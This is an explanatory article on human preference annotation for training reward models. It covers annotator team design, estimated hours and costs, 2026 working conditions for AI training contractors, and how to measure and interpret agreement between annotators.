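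Candidates scored higher on two of the four criteria if they judged as the researchers did. Selecting for agreement makes a team more consistent, but also filters out people who disagree with the researchers for good reasons. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening. These annotators agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Screening therefore seems to have made little difference to ordinary comparisons. It may have mattered more for sensitive prompts, but these were a small part of the work.

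### Why the team was small

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few full-time annotators. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. If the team had consisted of thousands of occasional workers, many would never have seen the latest instructions.

Training also adds less time per ranking when the team is small, because each annotator does more of the work. InstructGPT's rankings covered 51,094 prompts, or about 1,277 for each of 40 people. If learning the task takes five hours, that adds 14 seconds to each ranking. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, so five hours of training would have added four and a half minutes to each one, probably more than the comparison itself took.

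Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that 40 people can't represent everyone who will use the model. Nineteen of the 40 answered a voluntary survey. The published percentages for nationality correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. More than half the team didn't reply, so these figures are only a rough guide to its makeup.

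Language was another limit. A classifier identified about 96% of the dataset as English, and the true share may have been higher. Annotators usually skipped items outside their expertise, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. A translation can be enough to check whether an answer is correct, but not to judge whether the original reads naturally.

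Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The held-out annotators had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so accuracy could fall much further for people who differ more from the team.

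### Training annotators and checking for drift

The fullest account of how to run such a team comes from the earlier summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues thank 36 contractors by name for their work on it. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. Next they hired a few annotators, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group.

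New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. Immediately after some of the comparisons, they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

Once the main work had begun, the researchers usually collected only one judgment of each pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. But 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a pool that others also answered. This overlap gave the researchers a rough measure of each annotator's quality and disagreements to show annotators. The researchers also occasionally labelled pairs themselves.

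Shared items add to a team's work because they produce repeated judgments instead of new ones. If all 40 members of a team answer the same shared items, and these make up 10% of each person's work, the team needs about 11% more judgments to cover the same number of different items. At 20%, it needs about 24% more. Giving the shared items to only some of the annotators reduces the extra work but provides fewer comparisons between people.

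Annotators could raise difficult cases in a chat room, at office hours or sometimes in a video call with a researcher. Stiennon and colleagues kept good annotators throughout the project and dismissed the weakest. It is unclear whether the dismissals improved the reward model, since leaving out data from workers with poorer agreement did not help. The worst performers may already have gone, and a less reliable annotator's judgments can still contain useful information.

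Even a good team's standards can change, as annotators grow stricter with experience or new recruits see the task differently. Stiennon and colleagues call this "labeler drift". To detect it, they included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from a model trained only on demonstrations and the summary the Reddit user had written. The two sources of summaries stayed the same, so if annotators had chosen the model's summary 45% of the time in one month and 55% in the next, their standards would probably have changed. The rate stayed roughly constant.

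The check needs a fair number of comparisons, because chance alone can move the figure by about ten percentage points in either direction with 100 in a batch, and by about three with 1,000. It also can't detect changes that cancel out, so the overall figure might not move if half the team came to favour longer summaries and the other half shorter ones. Comparing annotators on the shared items would be more likely to reveal such a split.

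### How many hours the rankings took

Ouyang and colleagues did not report how many hours their annotators worked. We can estimate the total by multiplying the number of prompts by the time per ranking, but we would have to assume that time.

CH-Wang and colleagues provide the most precise measurement for long answers. Their annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose the better of two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. The researchers had designed the questions to be difficult, and annotators also had to skim a source document. The averages exclude unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks and distractions, though an employer who pays by the hour may have to pay for some of those too.

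InstructGPT's texts were mostly shorter. The median prompt in the reward model's training data had 64 tokens (roughly 50 English words), and the demonstrations that annotators wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. Most of the ranked completions came from models trained to imitate such demonstrations, so many were probably short too.

But annotators had to read four to nine completions of each prompt and answer nine questions about each one before ranking them. At the illustrative reading times used earlier, ranking four completions takes about five minutes and ranking nine takes about 11. If the nine questions take another 30 seconds per completion, the totals rise to about seven and 16 minutes. Koo and colleagues' crowd workers took only 5.8 minutes for 13 answers, but they did not have to fill in a form for each one.

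InstructGPT's annotation website recorded time. A published screenshot of the rating page shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds on page 3 of 11. But the page contains placeholder text instead of a real article, so the time is probably how long someone spent preparing the screenshot.

Ten minutes per ranking is therefore a reasonable central assumption, though the true average could plausibly be half or twice that. The table divides the hours equally among 40 people.

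| Assumed time per ranking | Training prompts (33,207) | Hours per person | Training and validation prompts (51,094) | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,767 hours | 69 | 4,258 hours | 106 |
| 10 minutes | 5,535 hours | 138 | 8,516 hours | 213 |
| 20 minutes | 11,069 hours | 277 | 17,031 hours | 426 |

At ten minutes per ranking, the whole team could have finished in just over five 40-hour weeks. At 20 minutes, it would have needed less than 11 weeks. A team of 40 was therefore large enough, provided most members worked full-time.

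These hours cover only one ranking of each prompt. The annotators also wrote about 10,100 of the prompts, produced demonstrations, went through training and evaluated the finished models. Any repeated judgments for measuring agreement would add more hours.

Stiennon and colleagues give the only published total for a similar project, but they say only that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". The set has 64,832 comparisons, so a total of 3,000 to 9,000 hours would mean 2.8 to 8.3 minutes for each. That time included writing down what each summary seemed to mean before the labeler saw the post. Since the summaries were only a sentence or two long, five minutes seems low for an InstructGPT ranking, which had several completions and a form for each.

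### What the hours cost

Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Payment per comparison would have rewarded skimming. Hourly pay lets an annotator spend longer on a hard pair without losing money, though some pressure to hurry remained because trainees had to reach a minimum speed.

Neither OpenAI team published the amount it paid. In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive, and all 19 were glad they had done it. The survey was anonymous, but the people who had hired the annotators sent it, and unhappy annotators may have quit before it was sent or not responded.

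The wage is unknown, but at ten minutes per ranking, each extra dollar of hourly pay adds about $8,500 to the cost of ranking all 51,094 prompts.

Advertised pay varied widely in 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the public job boards of companies that recruit for AI training work, listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The gap was widest in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median rate was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. Some individual offers were higher, with recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

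The next table applies some of these rates to the InstructGPT workload. The $45 rate comes from a 2026 account of an advertisement for copywriters.

| Advertised hourly rate | Kind of work | Cost of a ten-minute ranking | Cost of 51,094 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | Law, medicine and finance, lowest-paying platform | $4.00 | $204,000 |
| $45 | Copywriting, starting rate | $7.50 | $383,000 |
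| $300 | Law, medicine and finance, highest-paying platform | $50.00 | $2.6 million |
| $400 | Attorneys | $66.67 | $3.4 million |

These totals show what similar work might cost at today's advertised rates, not what OpenAI paid for InstructGPT, whose annotators were mostly generalists working several years earlier. They also show why a developer wouldn't want lawyers to rank answers to everyday questions, such as those about wine stains. They leave out the platform's charges and the researchers' time, which Stiennon and colleagues describe as significant.

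Whatever the sum was, Ouyang and colleagues considered it modest, saying that collecting the data and training InstructGPT together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation needed to train GPT-3. Annotators are a small additional expense for a company that has already paid for a large model, but $200,000 could be a university group's whole budget.

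A high hourly rate can also leave workers with a low monthly income if they get few hours. For example, someone who gets 20 hours of work in a month at $45 an hour earns $900, which is less than $6 an hour when spread over a full-time month of 160 hours. The developer pays only for the 20 hours worked, even if the worker turned down other jobs to stay available.

### Crowds, volunteers and experts

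Some projects, such as Community Alignment, need more annotators than a small team can provide. Most of these annotators will each do little work and never talk to a researcher, so the instructions must be short and clear enough to follow without a chat room, and most checks must be automatic.

OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chatbot, used more than 13,500 volunteers to write and rank messages. Using volunteers avoids wages, but organisers can't require them to work set hours or take on dull prompts. Because volunteers select themselves, a large group of them may be no more representative of the eventual users than a small paid team. OpenAssistant merged several volunteers' rankings of the same replies, which partly made up for the lack of close supervision.

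Experts are the most expensive option, but there is more reason to hire them as models improve. Almost anyone can tell after a minute's research that a hot wash is bad advice for a wine stain. But if two answers about contract law are fluent and plausible, a general annotator may have to choose by style, while a lawyer can recognise that one cites a rule that doesn't apply.

A good compromise is to first sort the prompts by whether they need a specialist. If 5% of the 51,094 prompts went to specialists at $300 an hour and the rest to general annotators at $24 an hour, the rankings would cost about $322,000, compared with $2.6 million if specialists ranked everything. General annotators may sort some prompts wrongly, though, because they may not recognise a question that is beyond them.

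### From ranking answers to writing criteria

Developers now use many of these experts to write the standards for judging answers instead of ranking answers. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers for an investigation that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that developers made this change because training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. A program can test code but not a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to define good work in such fields, at a total cost of billions of dollars.

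The experts can write their standards as a rubric for an AI judge. For the wine stain, a rubric might give three points for advice to blot the stain and two for advice to use cold water, and take away five for recommending a hot wash. Completions A and D would score 5, B would score 0 and C −5. This matches the annotator's ranking except that A and D tie, because the rubric has no criterion for useful detail. Someone comparing A and D side by side would notice the difference without having to predict it.

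Writing a rubric takes much longer than ranking. On one project that Dzieza describes, workers invented a user request, wrote an ideal answer and then listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. At ten minutes per prompt, an annotator could rank completions for 18 prompts in three hours.

The extra time a rubric takes can still be worthwhile because a ranking covers only the completions the annotator saw. An AI judge can apply a rubric to thousands of new completions of the same prompt while the policy is training. A reward model can also score new completions, but it has to generalise from rankings for other prompts, whereas the rubric lists what matters for this one. The advantage depends on the expert choosing the right criteria and the AI judge applying them correctly.

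Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing the bar exam for lawyers. The comparison is apt because examiners also decide what counts as a good answer before seeing the candidates' attempts. The same contractors may write "evals", which test a model, and rubrics, which developers also use to train it.

Experts also help to create the tasks. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that OpenAI and Anthropic have invested heavily in hiring experts to teach models new things in their fields, and in letting models practise in imitation versions of real apps, where a program can check whether the model completed a task such as making a booking. The headline suggests that it is becoming hard to find people who can still teach the models.

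Anthropic's list of paid tasks still includes ranking, and some of Dzieza's interviewees continued to assess ordinary chatbot conversations. No published figures show how working hours divide between ranking, scoring and writing rubrics, so the size of the shift away from ranking is uncertain.

### Working conditions in 2026

InstructGPT's annotators could ask questions of the researchers who would use their work, but many of today's annotators don't know which company they work for. Developers often hire them through intermediaries, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the largest. The intermediaries' workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates and people with full-time jobs who want extra income. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour and more, but describes even highly qualified workers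 as easy to replace.

Dzieza's investigation describes a worker, given the pseudonym Katya, who had moved from journalism to content marketing and then lost that work to AI. Mercor had an AI system interview her by webcam. To accept the job, she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and criteria for an unnamed client. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well.

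Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been counting on the income to rent a flat. Mercor next offered her work at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. This time she had to assess chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She worked until she could no longer stay awake because she was afraid that this job would end suddenly too.

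Others describe the same pressure. The blog Almost Social (2026) quotes an account of new tasks arriving at seven in the evening. A worker asked how long they would last, wanting to know "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody in charge answered, and the workers exchanged tips for staying awake. The narrator feared that professional jobs were becoming as insecure as driving a taxi or delivering food through an app.

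The standards workers must meet can also be unclear. In an extract published by Longreads, Dzieza writes that people can make decent money if they are fast and lucky, have the right expertise and satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". A screenwriter calls the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". An annotator who doesn't know how the platform measures productivity has reason to hurry over every task, including those that need careful checking.

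The companies, by contrast, emphasise their experts' qualifications, and Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Some of its contractors told Advisor Perspectives that the pay is excellent. Both accounts can be true, since work can have a high hourly rate and unpredictable hours. The interviews can't show how common either experience is, because dozens of people are a small part of this workforce and those with complaints may be more willing to talk. Workers who fear retaliation may also stay silent, and most of the workers in Dzieza's investigation asked for pseudonyms for that reason.

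These reports don't measure whether poor conditions lead to worse judgments. Platforms already record when people work and how long they take, so a developer could include shared items throughout each shift and check whether annotators agree less with their colleagues late at night, near the end of a long session or when they expect the work to run out.

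## Measuring how far annotators agree

Once several annotators have judged the same items, a developer needs a measure of how far they agree. Researchers use several measures, which are easy to misread because the same three rankings can score 0.56 on one and 0.82 on another.

### Five measures on one example

Suppose Maya, Omar and Tess rank the four completions about the wine stain. Maya ranks them A, D, B, C, as before. Omar prefers the short answer (D) to A, so his order is D, A, B, C. Tess puts the hot wash (C) above the chemistry (B) because it at least answers the question, so her order is A, D, C, B.

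The agreement rate is the share of pairs that two people rank in the same order. Maya agrees with Omar on five of the six pairs and with Tess on five, while Omar and Tess agree on four. The average is 78%, but people ranking at random would average 50%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. For two people it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person gives each answer. With each pair written in alphabetical order (A–B, A–C and so on), Maya prefers the first-named completion in four of the six pairs and Omar in three. By chance they would agree on 4/6 × 3/6 + 2/6 × 3/6 = 50% of pairs, so kappa is (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67.

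If we instead write Maya's favourite first in every pair, she chooses the first-named completion all six times and Omar chooses it five times. Chance agreement rises to 83%, and kappa falls to 0 for the same two rankings. The same problem arose with real data in *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use remembered preferences. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of situations made fair comparisons, and one accepted all 200 while the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because their answers had almost no variation. Shuffling the positions of completions largely avoids the problem for preferences, since each position then wins about half the time.

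Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of people, even if some skip items. It is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Maya, Omar and Tess disagree in four of the 18 comparisons between two people, or 22%. They gave 18 verdicts in all, ten for the first-named completion and eight for the other. Two verdicts drawn at random would differ 52% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.222/0.523 = 0.575. Alpha can also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) does this for five-point ratings of how similar two answers are. Annotators reached 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning.

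Kendall's tau compares two people's rankings by taking the number of pairs of completions they order alike, subtracting the number they order differently, and dividing the result by the total number of pairs. Maya and Omar score (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the average over the three pairs of people is 0.56. Without ties, tau is twice the agreement rate minus one, so its chance level is already 0. Some papers instead report the normalised Kendall tau distance, which is the share of pairs that two people order differently. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones and 0.17 for Maya and Omar. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses this distance to compare how people and models prioritise principles such as being helpful and avoiding racism.

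Kendall's W describes a whole group. Adding up the ranks that each completion received gives 4 for A, 5 for D, 10 for B and 11 for C. The more the annotators agree, the further these sums spread from their average of 7.5. For m people and n completions,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared differences from the average. Here S is 37 and W is 12 × 37 / (9 × 60) = 0.82. But W doesn't average 0 for random rankings. It averages 1/m, which is 0.33 for three people. The formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1) converts it into the average correlation between two people's ranks, which is 0.73 here.

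### What ties do to the numbers

Now suppose Omar can't choose between A and D and ties them for first place.

| Measure | People | Without the tie | With the tie | Treatment of the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Maya and Omar | 83% | 83%, 92% or 100% | Counts as a disagreement, counts as half an agreement, or drops out |
| Cohen's kappa | Maya and Omar | 0.67 | 0.70 | Counts as a third possible answer |
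| Krippendorff's alpha | All three | 0.575 | 0.61 or 0.71 | Counts as a third answer, or as halfway between the other two |
| Kendall's tau | Maya and Omar | 0.67 | 0.83 or 0.91 | Counts as neither agreement nor disagreement; the higher figure, tau-b, also adjusts the total |
| Kendall's W | All three | 0.82 | 0.89 | A and D share the rank 1.5, with a correction to the formula |

An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison where either person was indifferent. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties but don't explain how they counted them.

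Tau-b is the best choice for full rankings by two people, and averaging it over all pairs of annotators works well for a group. W is convenient for larger groups but must be reported with its chance level. Kappa and alpha are better suited to separate judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful, because they don't account for the six pairs of answers coming from one ranking. The agreement rate is the easiest measure to understand, and most projects that train reward models report it.

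### The main figures

The next table shows each published rate corrected for chance, assuming that people choose each option equally often. Chance agreement is then 50% for two options and 25% for four.

| Project and task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, completions | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
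| Stiennon and colleagues, two summaries | Annotators with researchers | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| | Annotators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, most cheerful of four continuations | Authors with each other | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 |
| | Authors with annotators | 44 ± 5% | 0.25 |
| | Annotators with each other | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four summaries | Authors with each other | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 |
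| | Authors with annotators | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 |
| | Annotators with each other | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 |

The InstructGPT rows assume that Ouyang and colleagues counted pairs, as their own comparison with the summarisation project suggests.

The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and annotators, but the appendix gives them as the agreement of annotators with each other. The table follows the appendix, which explains how the team collected the data: two authors each labelled 100 items per task that five annotators had already judged. On either reading, both figures are far below the authors' agreement with each other.

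Correcting for chance makes the projects easier to compare. Agreement of 73% on two options becomes 0.46, and 60% on four options becomes 0.47, so the OpenAI researchers agreed about equally well in both summarisation projects. The annotators' agreement rose much more, from 0.28 in 2019 to 0.44 in 2020, after Stiennon and colleagues began training them closely. Some of that gain may come from the task, because picking the best of four differs slightly from judging pairs. For example, Maya agrees with Omar on 83% of pairs and with Tess on just as many, but only Tess chooses the same winner as Maya.

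The margins of error for InstructGPT are 95% confidence intervals, while those of Stiennon and colleagues are one standard error, about half as wide. A 95% interval for agreement among their researchers would run from roughly 65% to 81%, so the data don't show that annotators agreed with researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other.

### Why the unscreened annotators agreed more

Ouyang and colleagues chose their main annotators partly for how often they agreed with researchers, yet the unscreened group agreed with one another 4.7 percentage points more often than the main group did. The InstructGPT paper doesn't explain the difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, although they may be too narrow if they were calculated as though pairs from the same ranking were independent.

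The most plausible reason is that the groups judged different items. The unscreened annotators helped evaluate finished models but produced no training data. Their comparisons included weak GPT-3 answers that were probably easy to reject. The screened annotators also ranked training completions, many of which came from similar models.

Agreement can depend heavily on which items annotators compare. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% on easier pairs, where one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person. If both InstructGPT groups had agreed at exactly these rates, the screened group's 72.6% would correspond to a set with 51% easy pairs, and the unscreened group's 77.3% to a set with 82%. The two groups could then have been equally reliable despite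 their different agreement rates.

Other explanations are possible. The instructions changed during the project, so the screened annotators' judgments may mix several versions of the rules. The unscreened group may also have had similar tastes by chance. The researchers would have had to give both groups the same items to find out whether screening helped or hurt.

### From agreement to accuracy

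An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that each annotator is right 73% of the time. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two annotators each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

p = [1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)] / 2 = 0.84

Each annotator is right about 84% of the time. Both are right on 70% of pairs, both are wrong on 3%, and they disagree on the remaining 27%.

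Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this model. If any two people, whether annotators or researchers, agree 72% of the time, the model predicts that the majority choice of three annotators will match a researcher's choice 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%.

The model makes three doubtful assumptions, the first of which is that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, and that people guess on the rest. They still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but each person is right only 73% of the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give an accuracy between 73% and 84%, provided that annotators never do worse than guessing, so 84% is an upper limit. The rough check suggests that the true accuracy for the summaries was nearer the top of this range, because majority votes wouldn't help if people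 were guessing on every hard pair.

Annotators may also make the same mistakes. If they all wrongly prefer a long, confident answer on 10% of pairs, they agree completely on those pairs. To agree 73% of the time overall, they need to agree on only 70% of the others. Their accuracy across all pairs then falls to about 73%, and this drop can't be detected from the agreement rate.

Some pairs of completions have no right answer, so annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. If 84% of annotators prefer detailed advice about a wine stain and 16% prefer a short version, two annotators picked at random will agree 73% of the time.

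### What this means for reward models

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose rankings they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. (An appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted the choices of an annotator from its training data about as well as another annotator would have. The comparison is approximate because accuracy and agreement may not have been measured on the same pairs of completions.

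A reward model may be able to match annotators' choices more often than annotators match each other's. If annotators make independent mistakes and are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would match their choices on 84% of pairs. On this assumption, the InstructGPT reward models were right on about 83% of pairs for annotators whose rankings they were trained on and 79% for the held-out group. But if annotators guess on hard pairs, no model can predict more than about 73% of their choices, and these reward models had almost no room to improve.

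Repeated judgments of the same pairs would help distinguish these cases by showing whether people split evenly on some pairs and agree on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues had only one annotator label most comparisons, to save money.

### Agreement on whole rankings

Few projects publish agreement on complete rankings. Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024), in *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, had three freelancers rank three replies at each of 104 points in conversations where an expert explains a scientific topic to a college student. One reply was the expert's own, and GPT-4 wrote the other two. The annotators could not rank replies as tied.

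Two of the annotators had a tau of 0.42, which means that they ordered 71% of pairs of completions alike, close to the InstructGPT figure. For all three annotators, tau was only 0.167, or 58% of pairs. If that is the average over the three possible pairings of annotators, the other two pairings averaged 0.04, hardly better than chance. A single annotator who had unusual tastes or ranked carelessly could cause this, because each annotator is in two of the three pairings. A developer should therefore look at each pairing before concluding that the task itself is unreliable.

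Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, measured agreement among five students who compared pairs of short replies to Russian propaganda. The students had no pairs in common, so the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each student's choices, used it to rank the replies, and compared the five rankings. Kendall's W averaged 0.376 for how persuasive the replies were and 0.237 for how likely people were to share them.

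With five people, random rankings would average 0.2. The figure for persuasiveness therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.22 between two students, and the figure for sharing to only 0.05. Kronfeld and colleagues point out that the true agreement is probably higher, because each student saw each reply only two or three times. That is too few comparisons to place a reply accurately among about 90 others. Giving students the same pairs would have measured agreement more directly but would have covered fewer replies.

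### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies give no clear sign that people now agree more than they did in 2022. For *TaP* (2025), three Chinese doctoral students judged 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and agreed almost 80% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is about 0.7 if they used all three options equally often, but 0.6 if they hardly ever chose a tie. The students had similar backgrounds, which may have raised their agreement.

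*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) shows how much agreement depends on ties. Six annotators judged 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one who agreed less with the others, which tends to raise the agreement score, and the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

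A kappa of 0.68 may describe about the same level of agreement as InstructGPT's 0.45. For their alpha, the researchers recorded each verdict as the name of the winning model, out of six. If each model wins equally often, this method puts chance agreement at 17%, even though only two models can win any given pair. Two people who agree on 73% of pairs would then have a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.46 if the researchers had recorded only whether the left or right answer won.

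Pooled judgments can look far more reliable than individual ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, reports split-half reliabilities (the match between two random halves of the judgments) of 0.966 and 0.975. The researchers warn that these figures don't set a ceiling on human performance. The figures also don't show that individuals agree, because the averages of two groups of 100 people will have a correlation of 0.96 even if any two people's judgments have a correlation of only 0.2. A high split-half reliability means that a developer has enough judgments to know the average preference, but many annotators may not share it.

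### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had first called the answer only slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (74%) otherwise. With only 29 comparisons, the 59% is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

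Testing how often annotators repeat their own choices gives a benchmark for agreement between people. Suppose two annotators have the same tastes, but each repeats their own choices only 68% of the time. If their lapses are independent, they will also agree with each other 68% of the time. They disagree because neither has a firm preference, but a developer who sees that figure might blame the instructions or the annotators' backgrounds.

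The experts who judged Chinese paintings were more consistent, repeating 78% to 93% of their choices. Corrected for chance, their agreement with themselves was 0.56 to 0.86, well above their agreement of 0.373 with one another. Most of their disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between them. The same comparison isn't possible for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues published no repeat judgments by the same annotator.

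In a repeat test, annotators who remember their first choice may simply make it again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two answers in reverse order. Reversing the order also exposes annotators who tend to choose one side of the screen.

Checking whether a person's choices are consistent with each other takes less work but is less informative. Kronfeld and colleagues found that 83% to 89% of each student's choices matched the ranking implied by all their choices. But the ranking came from those same choices, so even random answers would match it fairly often. The students' choices were significantly more consistent than random ones in 34 of 45 tests. This shows that the students were mostly not guessing, but not that they would have made the same choices a week later.

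## Why annotators rank the same completions differently

Tess ranked the hot wash (C) above the chemistry of wine stains (B), while Maya and Omar did the opposite. Any of four explanations could account for Tess's ranking. She may believe that hot water removes wine, or she may know that it doesn't but think a bad attempt at an answer is still better than a lecture. She may have found B and C equally useless and picked one. Or she may have taken the prompt to ask for any method, tested or not.

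*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, attributes disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that these interact. For example, readers with different backgrounds may interpret an ambiguous text differently. Annotators rank completions differently mainly because the completions are nearly equal in quality, the prompt or instructions are unclear, their tastes or values differ, or they make mistakes or take shortcuts. Giving the same items to several annotators helps to distinguish these causes, especially if some annotators judge the same pair twice.

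| Cause | One person judges the pair twice | Several people judge the pair | The same people judge other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal answers | Often switches | Split almost evenly | Sides change from pair to pair |
| Unclear prompt or instructions | Usually repeats the choice | Split by interpretation, and give reasons that describe different tasks | Agree again once the task is clear |
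| Taste or values | Repeats the choice | Split | The same people side together on similar pairs |
| One person's mistake | Often corrects a slip, but repeats a false belief | One person differs from the rest | A careless person differs from everyone |
| A shortcut that everyone takes | Repeats the choice | Nearly all agree | Nearly all agree, and favour the same feature each time |

Researchers can't tell from a split vote alone why annotators disagreed. Ten people choosing by coin toss will split 5–5 or 6–4 about two thirds of the time, and so will ten people drawn from a population in which half firmly prefer each answer. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, enough to find the contested ones. The median annotator also took part in 26 conversations, so researchers can check whether the same people keep siding with each other.

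### Answers of nearly equal quality

In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that the weakest annotators agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, while the best annotators agreed with them on about 85% of the easiest. Difficulty seems to explain most of this range, because the researchers' agreement with one another also rose from 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest. On the hardest pairs, even the weakest annotators matched a researcher about as often as another researcher did.

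Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, estimated difficulty without people. Two AI models each judged every pair ten times, and the researchers recorded the share of the 20 verdicts that went to the more popular answer. Human annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time when this share was below 70%, and 79% of the time when it was above 90%. A developer could therefore use AI judges to predict which pairs will divide people. But people still disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs that the AI judges found clear, so closeness can't be the only cause.

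People also seem to agree more about bad answers than good ones. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 31 language models to 90 questions about Korean culture and society. Each answer went to two of their 15 annotators, who scored it from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. The two annotators gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by at least two points 17.1% of the time. Agreement was highest for answers scored 1 and fell steadily as scores rose to 5.

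It makes sense that annotators agreed more on bad answers than on good ones, because some failures are obvious. Some of the Korean answers switched to English mid-sentence, and others stopped before they were finished. Two good answers may differ only in emphasis or depth. The pattern could also be partly due to chance, since many of the 31 models were small and weak, which probably made low scores common, and two people will match more often on a score they both use a lot. The annotators also scored answers rather than ranking them, so the pattern may not hold for rankings.

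If the pattern also holds for rankings, better models make annotation harder. When a policy no longer writes obviously bad answers, annotators have only close comparisons to make, so their agreement can fall even if they work as carefully as before. This may be one reason agreement has not clearly risen since InstructGPT.

### Unclear prompts and instructions

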